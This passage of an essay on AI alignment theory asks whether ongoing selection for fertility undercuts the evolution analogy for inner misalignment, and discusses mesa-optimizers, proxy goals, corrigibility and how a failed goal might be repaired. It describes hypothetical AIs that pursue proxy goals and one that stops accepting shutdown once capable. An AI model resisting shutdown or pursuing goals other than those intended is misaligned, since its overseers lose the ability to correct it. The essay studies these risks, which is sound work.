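# Does Ongoing Selection for Fertility Weaken the Evolution Analogy for Inner Misalignment?

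## Inner misalignment and the comparison with human evolution

Inner misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system has learned and the objective its developers trained it on. It can arise because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose a score (a loss or a reward) and run gradient descent, a procedure that works out how each of the system's internal numbers, its weights, affects the score, then nudges every weight in the direction that improves it. Repeating this produces a system that scores well, but developers do not specify what goals, if any, the system pursues when it does so.

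People who worry about inner misalignment often point to humans. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans invented contraception. If selection on a single criterion produced minds that do not have that criterion as their goal, training an AI on a criterion might have the same result.

### Two optimizers, two objectives

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system itself represents. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any search. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's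 weights. The network it produces may be one too if, for instance, it predicts the results of several plans and picks the one it ranks highest.

In that case there are two optimizers, and one of them made the other. Hubinger and colleagues call the maker the base optimizer and its product the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Outer optimizer and inner optimizer are plainer names for the same pair. The outer optimizer scores agents on an outer objective, which in training is the loss or reward. The inner optimizer has a goal of its own, and that goal is simply whatever the search happened to find that produced good scores. In symbols, with the names changed to match:

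$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{outer}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule for how to act. The agent picks the policy that does best by its own goal, and the outer optimizer picks the weights whose policy does best by the outer objective. The outer objective scores only the policy, not the inner goal directly. So if two inner goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they get the same score, and the score can't favour one over the other.

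The paper's toy case is an agent that learns to run mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things will earn exactly the same reward. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may head for the door, or it may head, quite competently, for a red object. (It may also just flounder, which is a less worrying failure.)

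This kind of change, from the situations that shaped an agent to the ones it now faces, is called a distribution shift. "Reach red things" is a proxy goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake because pursuing it used to score well. Hubinger and colleagues give another example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It cleans well until it discovers it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

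Whether the developers chose the right objective is a separate question, which the paper calls outer alignment. If they had carelessly written a reward for touching red things, an agent that chased red things would have learned its objective perfectly, and the failure would be one of outer alignment.

### Why animals do not calculate fitness

Evolution fits the same scheme, with natural selection as the outer optimizer and each generation as one step, like a weight update in gradient descent. The outer objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. Relatives count because they tend to carry the same genes. If a woman has a rare gene variant, her full sister has a 50% chance of having it too, so a variant that leaves her with one fewer child but her sister with three more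 can still spread.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, argue that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" and not as "fitness-maximizers". Selection acts over many generations on the inherited mechanisms that produce behaviour. It cannot adjust what one person does in one situation, and animals shaped by it need not think about fitness or want it. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They would ask what salt preference people inherited, if any, and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt raises Susan's fitness. Some inherited mechanisms do work by seeking goals, but these are immediate goals, like staying warm or protecting an infant.

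Hubinger and colleagues suggest that selection produced proxy goals, such as avoiding pain, rather than the goal of fitness itself because proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than avoiding pain. Early humans also had no way to observe DNA, so any concept of genetic fitness would have had to be innate and encoded in the genome.

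In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early statement of the comparison, Yudkowsky (2007) points out that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. When that ability appeared, brains used it to pursue the rewards they already sought, such as sugar, sex, status and company. Adding planning to existing desires was a far smaller change than rebuilding those desires around fitness.

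Tooby and Cosmides disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a pure fitness-seeker could exist. They think a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. He thinks a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle, but that natural selection could not produce one. This matters for the comparison with AI because, if no mind could hold fitness as a goal, humans' failure to hold it is weak evidence about simpler objectives that a network could represent.

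Proxies work only while the world stays the way it was when they formed. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that present conditions do not explain an organism's present design, because selection in earlier generations produced it. If the environment changes in a way the design relied on it not to, a trait that once helped an organism reproduce can stop helping. This is evolutionary mismatch, the biological counterpart of the blue doors.

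### What contraception did

For nearly all of human history, sex between a fertile man and woman led to pregnancy often enough that genes for wanting sex spread. A separate desire for pregnancy would have added little. Genes that made parents attached to a baby after birth also spread, because a neglected baby was likely to die. Humans ended up with a desire for sex, attachment to partners, love for the children they have and, in many people, some wish to have children at all. The desire for sex is a proxy goal, like the robot's love of sweeping, because acting on it led to reproduction whether or not anyone had reproduction in mind.

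Condoms, the pill and sterilisation then weakened the causal link between sex and reproduction by letting couples have sex with little chance of conceiving. The desire for sex did not change in response. Yudkowsky observes that sexual pleasure does not depend on any check of whether the act could produce a child, and that humans have no instinctive revulsion at condoms. In earlier generations, there was little selection pressure for either such a check or such a revulsion.

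So people satisfy their desire for sex and use their intelligence to avoid pregnancy. Many stop at one or two children when they could have had more. Some have none, which Hubinger and colleagues offer as a possible example of behaviour that scores badly on evolution's objective. A person who understands inclusive fitness can still choose to take the pill, because learning what the outer objective was does not make anyone adopt it.

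The example is imperfect, because many people want children very much, and some go to great trouble and expense to have them. Contraception mostly prevents births that people do not want, so where it is easy to get, family size depends more than it used to on how many children people want.

### The warning for AI

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to live up to intense scrutiny. Later writers have relied on the comparison much more heavily than they did.

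Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and several of them draw on human evolution. According to one, even heavy training on an exact, simple objective does not instill that objective as a goal the system will keep pursuing in new conditions. The essay cites humans as evidence because they came from "the only case we know about" in which an outer process produced general intelligence.

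In another entry, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour diverged from fitness late, long after humans took up farming. Many technologies, including contraception, arrived very quickly relative to selection, and many of the assumptions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. He expects a sharp gain in AI ability to break many safeguards at once in the same way. He also gives a reason why ability should survive such a jump when good goals do not. A creature with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and these failures push its beliefs back towards the truth. No such failure corrects a goal that has matched the outer objective in every case so far but departs from it elsewhere.

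Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, built an essay around that asymmetry, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, into fields like physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour will not. His "central analogy" is to apes that ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of fitness, since they could not reason about it. Their human descendants can reason about fitness, but they still eat for the taste and have invented condoms.

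Soares compares general competence to a well that systems slide into, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. In his account, training draws a system towards general competence whatever its goal is, but the goal itself can vary freely, with no comparable pull towards the one its developers intended. He imagines a company that trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, finds this easy, and decides that alignment is easy. Once the system is much more capable, it can see that being shut down would prevent it from getting whatever it wants, and it stops behaving as it was trained to. Soares writes that he is summarizing his position flatly "instead of arguing for it".

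The best-known version is in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Food is more prominent there than sex. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the chapter describes how prehistoric people who liked the taste of sugar got more energy and left more descendants, who went on to manufacture sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) lists contraception, ice cream and sucralose among the human tastes that the book treats as very hard to have predicted.

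*AGI Ruin* stresses that the inner goal will differ from the outer objective, while the book also holds that nobody will be able to foresee how. In a passage that Hanson quotes, it calls the link between training and eventual goals "unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

An online supplement to the chapter, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, applies the argument to current AI by comparing chatbots to squirrels. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts. Doing so as part of a plan to pass on its genes would require some grasp of winter, eating, mating and how these connect, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could manage that. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar probably happened with chatbots that flatter their users. Training often reinforced flattery, and the models seem to have picked up an impulse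 to flatter that persists even when a user is sliding into psychosis and praise will harm them. The flattery is well documented, but the claim that it comes from a squirrel-like drive is their interpretation.

### A modest claim and a strong one

These writings make two claims that need different amounts of evidence. The modest claim is that training an agent on X need not produce an agent that wants X. Contraception is enough to support this, because one clear case refutes the idea that an outer process always copies its objective into the agents it makes. Few people defend that idea. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between an AI pessimist and an AI optimist, even the optimist calls it "a really dumb idea". She remains optimistic because she thinks developers can learn which kinds of training produce which goals, and choose accordingly. She also doubts that human tastes were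 so unpredictable, and thinks aliens who had studied early humans could have guessed that civilised ones would care about sex and sugar. Her views are compatible with the modest claim, which doesn't specify how often an agent's goals differ from its training objective, or by how much.

The strong claim is that the difference is disastrous once the agent is powerful. The book's version, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. This conclusion doesn't follow from humans' use of condoms without further premises.

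For the analogy to predict catastrophe, the gap between what an agent wants and what it was selected for has to widen as the agent gains power. Soares argued for this on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that a small difference between what people enjoyed and what kept them healthy became a big one when technology gave them fast food and Doritos. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* describes an extreme future in which people move their minds onto computers, still love their children, and abandon DNA altogether. That would be a catastrophe by the standard of gene-copying, but it has not happened. The divergence so far is milder, since people have fewer children than they could but still number more than eight billion.

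The strong claim also depends on the agent having goals that would leave no place for human beings if a powerful agent pursued them hard, and sweeteners and condoms provide little evidence about that. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would be grounds for condemning any descendants whose values change, including human ones. People also disagree about whether gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection for the comparison to work at all. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the results of natural selection had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly.

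Finally, the agent can do the damage only if nothing corrects it first. Whether humans meet this condition is less settled than the usual account suggests. Modern contraception is very recent by evolutionary standards, and the drives it exposed evolved under older conditions, but selection has not stopped. People still differ in how many children they have, and any inherited trait that leads to more children will tend to become more common. Tooby and Cosmides describe ongoing selection as a process that produces "future but not present adaptations", which explains why the mismatch exists now and allows that it might not last. Yudkowsky granted in 2007 that another billion years of selection might well produce true fitness-maximizers, if intelligent beings were foolish enough to let it run that long. Some people now answer the warning this way, and expect selection to close the gap in humans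 and AI training to do the same for the proxy goals it produces. This raises the question of whether the human example still serves as a warning if the process that gave humans their proxy goals is still acting on them.

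## The argument that selection will realign human drives with reproduction

### Fertility and contraception before AI

People predicted that contraception would select against its users long before anyone applied the idea to AI. The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher made this argument in the last chapters of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). When couples can choose how many children to have, family size depends on temperament and conscience as well as on health. If children inherit some of that temperament, people with little inclination to limit their families will leave more descendants than others, and that inclination will become rarer. Fisher compared this to a population gaining immunity to a disease.

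Fisher's motive was eugenic. Da Cruz and Waisse, in *Ronald A. Fisher and the improvement of humankind*, argue that an interest in differential fertility (some groups having more children than others) lay behind his work in both statistics and evolutionary theory. Fisher believed that biological decline would bring down every civilisation unless the people he regarded as well-born had more children, and he campaigned for family allowances to encourage them. The selection argument requires only that inherited differences affect how many children people have, so it doesn't depend on ranking people this way.

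In *The Next Million Years* (1952), the physicist Charles Galton Darwin argued that voluntary birth control would defeat itself, because people with the strongest wish for children would have the largest families and pass that wish on. He called the people who limit their families *Homo contracipiens* and expected a variety he called *Homo progenitivus* to replace them eventually, though he thought it might take hundreds of generations. He was a grandson of Charles Darwin and a godson of Francis Galton, who formulated the principles of eugenics. *The Chief Sea Lion among other Wild Animals* (Blaney, 2012) describes C. G. Darwin as a committed eugenist who was involved with the Eugenics Society for over thirty years.

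The ecologist Garrett Hardin took up this prediction in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay on why people overuse shared resources. He argued that appeals to conscience could not hold population down, because people who respond to them have fewer children than people who ignore them, and so become a smaller share of each generation. He added that this happens whether children get their attitudes from genes or from upbringing. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but if large families spread only through upbringing, the inherited drives stay as they were, and the claim that selection is repairing them loses its support.

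Darwin and Hardin both wanted population growth to stop, so they saw selection for wanting children as a threat. Some people in the debate about AI find the same prediction reassuring.

### People being "retrained"

The prediction came up again in a discussion of whether humans pursue genetic fitness at all. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) asked readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served reproduction more efficiently. He then asked whether they would agree to be killed if something would use their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. A being whose only goal was fitness would eagerly accept, but most people find the idea abhorrent.

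Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed in the comments. She knew people who made all their major life decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind. She granted that they were a small minority, which she blamed on how fast the environment had changed. Birth control had separated the sex drive from reproduction, but it had also created a new selection pressure. Within a few generations, she argued, the only people alive will be descendants of people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive, so evolution "will now select directly on desire for kids". In her view, humans are fitness-maximizers who are "currently heavily being 'retrained'". In machine learning, developers retrain a model when the data it has to handle has changed.

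Tekofsky then wrote a longer essay, now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, in which she modified Soares's extreme offer so that everyone who accepted got a hundred offspring, or even ten. She would turn the offer down herself. But she argued that the few people who accepted would soon fill the world with their descendants, and hardly anyone would be left who found the offer abhorrent. On this view, we can learn little about the tastes of people several generations from now by surveying people today.

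Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, makes a related argument. His main claim is that evolution did not fail with humans, since there are so many of them (whether headcount is the right measure is a separate question). He accepts that many people now live in ways that do little to spread their genes, and attributes this to a phase in which variation outpaces selection. A very successful species can try many different strategies at once, most of which will do badly in terms of fitness. He would expect the few that do well to dominate eventually, but he thinks AI is likely to arrive first.

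Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) treats this kind of selection as a final safeguard. He thinks evolution gave humans many overlapping mechanisms that lead to children, any of which may fail in a particular person. It also produced some people who consciously try to have descendants, and he suggests that this wish partly drove the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines. He argues that if the other mechanisms started to fail too often, the genes behind this conscious pursuit "would inevitably become more common".

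Tekofsky is clearer than Cannell about when the selection happens. If people who want children have more of them than people who don't, and children partly inherit that desire, then selection is already under way, even in a rich society where almost every child survives. It does not have to wait until the phase of variation ends and times get harder.

### How quickly selection could correct the error

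A commenter on Cannell's post argued that natural selection "is error correcting." The commenter noted that the world fertility rate was 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 usually quoted for a stable population. Many developed countries are well below 2.1, but on this view their populations will shrink while groups with larger families, such as the Amish, take their place. The commenter did not expect the correction to be pleasant. People might come to love having children more than sex, but they might also become less intelligent or more likely to forget to use condoms.

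Another commenter agreed that a population would shift in these directions within "a few handfuls of generations", but doubted that evolutionary timescales matter now, because people can change how they live faster than selection can change what they inherit. The commenter also suspected that evolution would have made people want more children long ago if it could easily do so, and that today's differences in family size are therefore probably more cultural than biological. Such differences would be fragile, because even communities with strong beliefs about large families are open to outside influence.

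The suspicion about the distant past isn't very strong evidence, since a stronger wish for children gave little reproductive advantage before reliable contraception and may give much more now. The point about culture is harder to dismiss, because two groups can differ in family size without having inherited different drives.

Estimates of how long the change would take vary widely. Darwin wrote of hundreds of generations, while Tekofsky and PashaKamyshev, both commenters under Soares's post, wrote of a few. PashaKamyshev thought that people's instincts about when to have children might be malfunctioning in modern conditions but expected humanity to adapt "in a small number of generations".

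A simple calculation gives a sense of what each estimate requires. Suppose that one type of person raises *w* times as many children as everyone else, that people always have children with their own type, and that every child turns out like its parents. If the type makes up a share *p* of one generation and *p′* of the next, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ratio of this type to everyone else grows by a factor of *w* each generation. If the type starts at 1% of the population, it makes up half after ln 99 / ln *w* generations. When *w* is 1.5, so that these people have three children for every two that others have, that takes about eleven generations, or roughly three centuries. To reach half in four generations, they would need to have more than three times as many children as everyone else. Over two hundred generations, an advantage of a little over 2% is enough.

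Real inheritance is much looser than this, because children resemble their parents only in part and people often have children with someone whose wishes differ from their own. The true times would therefore be longer. This makes Tekofsky's estimate of a few generations hard to defend if she means the small minority who plan their whole lives around offspring. The estimate is easier to defend if she means people with an ordinary wish for children, because that wish is already common. But selection would then have much less to change, and it would produce people who want two or three children rather than people who pursue fitness.

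### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out every step from human fertility to AI. Put together, the correction argument runs like this:

1. Human drives and reproduction have come apart.
2. People differ, partly by inheritance, in how far their drives lead them to have children, so selection acts on the difference.
3. This selection will bring human drives back into line with reproduction.
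4. Outer optimizers do this in general. When a proxy goal stops scoring well, they change the agents until the agents score well again.
5. AI training is an outer optimizer of this kind, and it will keep running after proxy goals fail.

The conclusion is that training will repair the failed proxy goals of AI systems, as selection is repairing those of humans.

Some who expect selection to realign human drives with reproduction are reluctant to accept that the two have diverged. PashaKamyshev argued that a couple who have two children instead of four may doubt that they could equip four to succeed, and that most people behave as if they want enough descendants rather than as many as possible. Rob Bensinger asked whether happier and wealthier children go on to have more offspring. Wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so a parent who cared only about fitness should at least be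 tempted to raise many poor children with few options, and it would be odd for them to find the idea revolting. Another commenter, cubefox, pointed out that most couples in rich countries could have more than five children but have fewer than 1.5 on average. On this evidence, the preference for offspring is weak, even though natural selection could have made it strong.

If PashaKamyshev were right, humans would be a poor warning about inner misalignment, but they also couldn't show that selection repairs it, because there would be nothing to repair. Cannell avoids this difficulty. He thinks evolution has mostly succeeded with humans and would have favoured other mechanisms if the existing ones had failed. He may be right, but a repair that has not yet been needed provides less evidence about AI than one that people could observe.

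Defenders of the argument also give too little support for the step from selection on inherited differences to realigned drives. Selection favours any inherited trait that leads to more children in present conditions, which could include carelessness with contraception as well as a stronger wish for children. Someone who has three children through carelessness has more reproductive success than someone who has one by design, even though the careless person's drives are no more directed at reproduction than before.

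Tekofsky's talk of retraining suggests that outer optimizers in general correct failed proxies, but Cannell made the comparison with AI explicit. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the pseudonymous commenter TekhneMakre, he compared the genetic evolution of brains to the technological evolution of AI. Engineers try out many designs, combine ideas from earlier ones, and keep what works. On this view, the outer optimizer is the whole research industry, and a single training run is one of its many experiments. A bad system is no more of a disaster than one person who leaves no children, because a population can do well even when most of its members do not.

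Cannell acknowledged that the comparison would fail if the first AI to pass some threshold of ability could suddenly take over the world. That would be like one medieval person conquering the world with powerful magic. The outcome would then depend on that person's desires rather than on the average of everyone's.

### First replies

The pseudonymous commenter tailcalled agreed with nearly everything Tekofsky predicted. People vary in how much they pursue fitness, and those who pursue it pass on their genes, so in the long term humans should come to pursue it directly, barring an upheaval such as an AI catastrophe. "So yes eventually these sorts of people will win," tailcalled wrote. But Tekofsky herself had called such people a small minority, so most humans today are not fitness-maximizers.

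The premises about humans can all be true without refuting the modest claim that an outer optimizer can produce agents whose goals differ from its objective. Even if selection later changes these agents' descendants, it still produced such agents for a time. A temporary mismatch could matter a great deal if the agent were powerful.

Tekofsky answered that humans were much better optimized for fitness before the industrial revolution, and especially before farming. That is probably true of their behaviour, but it doesn't show that their goals were different. Earlier humans could have had the same drives as people today and left more descendants simply because they had no reliable contraception.

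Thomas Kwa replied that developers might select an AI for being corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, while it is still less able than humans. Kwa asked whether it would stay corrigible once it became much more able. Humans are discouraging evidence, because a typical woman who wants to raise children well does not try to maximize her fitness by donating eggs, looking for ways around the limits on donation, or getting her male relatives to donate sperm. Kwa allowed that if the environment stabilized, further selection might make people who do such things a majority, but added that "we might not have additional selection pressure in the AGI case" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities).

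Kwa therefore grants, at least for the sake of argument, that selection could realign humans, but rejects the assumption that AI training will keep running after the failure. Developers may finish training a model before it meets the situation in which its proxy fails, or the failure may leave nobody able to train it again.

In the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre similarly conceded that, given enough time, evolution would make humans pursue fitness more strategically, and that this "may already be happening". TekhneMakre then compared this to AI development, where people keep the changes that produce something useful and patch the behaviour they notice and dislike. If they could keep patching forever, the system might end up with the values they want. But the same criteria could produce a very powerful AI well before that, just as selection produced intelligent humans well before it produced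 humans who want fitness.

Another objection to Cannell's post concerned the general claim about outer optimizers. One commenter agreed that natural selection probably corrects temporary mismatches as people who love children replace people who don't, but did not see why the same should hold for AI. Natural selection is a simple process that favours one simple thing, whatever leaves more copies. Nothing can make it reward something else, and no developer has to decide what it should reward. If a training process rewards the wrong thing in some situation, longer training strengthens the wrong behaviour in that situation.

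### Why Tekofsky withdrew her essay

Tekofsky no longer endorses her longer essay. She left it online with a note explaining that she had used "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which a student who optimizes for grades may still spend one evening a week with a partner. Soares had meant something much stricter. One commenter suggested that the important question was whether a person runs an open-ended, creative search for more ways to greatly increase fitness, which hardly anyone does.

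Several examples helped to persuade Tekofsky. She had mentioned fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to father children by their patients, which looks about as close to pure fitness-seeking as a person can get. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that none of these doctors seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring, though a doctor's savings would pay for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. She also described how, during her first pregnancy, she began to experience herself as part of an organism that spans generations. A commenter pointed out that someone who cared about fitness as such would already have felt that way about her cousins and their children, in proportion to the genes they shared. A change that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's evolved attachment to her own children.

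Her withdrawal bears directly on whether some people are fitness-maximizers now, and much less on whether selection is changing people. She thought the discussion had settled that humans might eventually become fitness-maximizers. The commenter who had discussed her pregnancy replied that even this was not very plausible, because fitness is an abstract idea that evolution cannot easily encode in a brain. For instance, evolution cannot build in how to square a number, but it can make children enjoy moving and stacking objects, so that they learn how many rocks will cover the floor of a hut. Similarly, it might produce people who readily adopt the habits of a religious community with large families, without giving them a wish to spread their genes.

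A serious objection to the claim that selection will realign human drives with reproduction is that it would replace one proxy for reproduction with another that works in present conditions. A later technology could break the new proxy as contraception broke the old one. For example, people with a strong attachment to babies might become just as attached to a convincing artificial baby. Defenders of the correction argument can answer that selection would then act again, but the outcome would depend on how fast selection acts compared with how fast new inventions appear.

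### Which premise matters most

Applied to AI, the argument relies most on the claim that training will continue after proxy goals fail. If selection proved too weak or slow to realign human drives, defenders of the argument would lose their main example, but gradient descent might still repair an AI's goals. Even if selection fully realigned human drives, that would not help with an AI that nobody was training any more.

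"Keep running" also has to mean that training includes situations in which the proxy fails, and that it scores the failure as a failure before the system does something people cannot undo. In humans the first part happens automatically, because selection acts wherever people live. A couple who use contraception and have no children leave fewer copies of their genes in the same environment where their drives no longer lead to reproduction. AI developers usually train a model in one set of situations and then release it into another. The agent that learned to run mazes with red doors will keep heading for red objects until someone trains it in a maze where the door is blue.

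## What would count as repairing a proxy goal

Suppose someone retrains the maze agent with blue doors, and it starts reaching doors again. Its score has recovered, but we can't tell from the score whether its goal is now to reach doors or to reach anything red or blue. The claim that selection will bring human drives back into line with reproduction is ambiguous in the same way, because three different outcomes would fit it.

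The weakest kind of repair is recovery, in which people have more children again, for whatever reason. In refitting, people's inherited drives change so that acting on them leads to children even where contraception is cheap and reliable. In internalisation, people come to value genetic fitness itself, and want children only as a way of spreading their genes. Recovery is easy to observe, since governments count births. Refitting and internalisation concern what people want and why, so a rising birth rate is weak evidence for either.

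### More births without new drives

If a government banned contraception and enforced the ban, births would rise within a year. The ban would restore the conditions in which the desire for sex led to children, but it wouldn't change what people wanted, so births would fall once it ended. AI developers can do something similar by keeping a model away from unfamiliar situations. That may be a sensible precaution, but it leaves the model's goal unchanged.

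Selection for carelessness with contraception would also raise births without giving anyone a stronger wish for children. The rise would outlast a ban, because people themselves would have changed. But a man who has six children because he doesn't bother with condoms has no new goal. He wants sex and doesn't much mind whether it leads to children. If his partners start using an implant that prevents pregnancy for years without upkeep, he will stop having children even if he is just as careless.

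A devout woman who has nine children because she believes they are a blessing is closer to refitting. She wants children, and her wish leads to births even though contraceptives are widely available. But her religion may explain most of that wish. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, attributes much of people's remaining pursuit of reproduction to culture, and expects that someone raised where having babies was "gauche" would want them less. If so, the devout woman may have the same inherited drives as a childless neighbour, and her grandchildren may have small families if they leave the faith. She also doesn't value fitness as such, and would probably be horrified if she were offered twice as many descendants on condition that none of them shared her religion.

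### Children by the hundred

Men who father hundreds of children by sperm donation look like the best candidates for internalisation. Stadtmauer (2026) describes two of them in *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100*. dynomight mentions a Dutch donor, presumably the same man, who may have 1,000 children. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell cites men who go to great lengths to donate for little or no pay as evidence that some people strongly pursue fitness. TekhneMakre agreed that the most prolific donors probably count, but thought there were very few of them.

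Even these men may not value fitness. A donor might enjoy being in demand, want to help infertile couples, or like having children all over the country. To find out, one could ask him to stop donating and instead pay for his sister's fertility treatment. A niece carries on average a quarter of his genes and a child of his own carries half, so three extra nieces spread more copies of his genes than one extra child. He would give up one child for three nieces if he cared about inclusive fitness, but not if he wanted to father as many children as possible.

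As dynomight points out, if a liking for sperm donation were inherited, selection for it would be "astronomical". Under the simple assumptions of the earlier calculation, a type of man with a hundred times as many children as other men would go from one in a million to half of all men in three generations. In practice, the demand for donated sperm would run out long before that. The trait that spread would also be another proxy, a fondness for donating, and a strict limit on the number of children per donor would be enough to stop it from tracking reproductive success.

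In a comment on So8res's post, Rob Bensinger suggested a sharper test. He asked for cases where making children less happy, less intelligent or less psychologically stable would lead to more descendants. A parent who valued fitness itself would accept the trade, while one who wanted many happy children would be torn, and most parents would surely refuse.

Tekofsky conceded that poorer parents tend to have more children, but suggested that richer ones might overestimate how much a good start in life adds to the number of their descendants. They would then be bad at maximizing fitness rather than uninterested in it. This doesn't explain why the trade is repellent, since someone who had only miscalculated would welcome the correction. Tekofsky also wrote that she identified with a family "strain" that did not include her own mediocre eyesight. Any genes behind her eyesight are as much hers as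 the rest, so she seems to care about something other than copies of her genes.

Soares offered a related test in the So8res post, asking whether parents would think almost everything of value was gone if their children moved from flesh to silicon and no longer had genomes. Many parents would go on loving such children. People who use donated eggs or sperm already go to great trouble to raise a child who lacks one parent's genes. Selection could make the wish to raise a child much stronger and more common without making anyone care about genes.

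### Dividing fitness into smaller goals

A list of the drives involved makes it easier to see what refitting would have to change. dynomight takes seven goals from a 2010 psychological model and scores each from 0 (modern people ignore it completely) to 10 (they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did). The scores are guesses, as dynomight admits.

| Sub-goal | dynomight's score |
| --- | --- |
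| Immediate physical needs, such as food and warmth | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Affiliation with friends and family | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average score is 8.2, which dynomight finds remarkably high. Choosing goals that people already pursue, such as watching short videos on their phones, could inflate the average, so dynomight includes only lasting goals that plausibly helped people reproduce in the past. If the scores are even roughly right, people have kept most of their old goals and still have far fewer children than they could.

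dynomight considers two explanations. One is that the list leaves out something important. Donating sperm or eggs is now by far the most effective way for a person to spread genes, but nothing like it existed when these drives evolved, so hardly anyone cares about it. The other is that the parenting drive is too weak, since most people in Western countries could have more children if they cared more about having them. Selection could respond by strengthening the parenting drive or by adding a desire to donate. Both would be refitting, and the result would still be a list of things people want for their own sake.

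It is less clear whether selection could go further and make people internalise fitness as a goal. In the comments on the So8res post, Quintin Pope argued that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to value it. James Payor replied that they did have some sense of the number of their descendants and the power of their family, and that he shares some of those values. Pope agreed that they had related concepts and added that people do tend to value these. We would expect this if selection can make people value things they already have concepts for, but has much more trouble making them value an abstract quantity. People now have the concept of fitness, which removes one obstacle, but someone who already wants a large family gains little further advantage from valuing fitness as well.

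### Repair by replacement

Selection can make a population better adapted without changing the drives of anyone in it. Suppose that half of a hundred women want three children and half want one, that every woman has the number she wants, and that every daughter wants the same number as her mother. The women have two children each on average. Three quarters of their daughters have mothers who wanted three, so the daughters have two and a half children each on average. The average rises because the women who wanted three had more daughters, but no woman changed how many children she wanted.

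Philosophers disagree about how far selection explains the traits of individuals. In 1984 Elliott Sober argued that it does not explain why any particular organism has the traits it has. Birch (2012) notes in *The negative view of natural selection* that, on Sober's view, selection may still explain why a trait arises in a population. Birch rejects Sober's argument because he thinks it relies on a faulty test of when one fact helps to explain another. But the dispute is about explanation, and whoever is right, selection does not alter the drives of someone already born.

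Unlike selection, gradient descent changes the weights of the network that failed, so the same model behaves differently after the update. Developers also repair by replacement when they train a successor and withdraw the old model. Cannell's comparison of evolution with the AI industry relies on repair by replacement.

The difference matters most when an individual system can do a lot of harm. If a company replaces a flawed model with a better one, any copies of the old model that customers are still running keep their old goals. Each year's models could be better aligned than the last, and one already in use could still be dangerous. Editing a model's weights avoids that problem for the edited copy, but that copy may have acquired either the intended goal or only a new proxy.

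Cannell trusts large populations even when most of their members are misaligned, because he expects individual errors to average out. That might hold for people, who differ in many ways. It's much less reassuring for AI, because a million copies of one model share the same weights, so if the model's goal is wrong, the copies will tend to err in the same direction.

### Measuring evolutionary success

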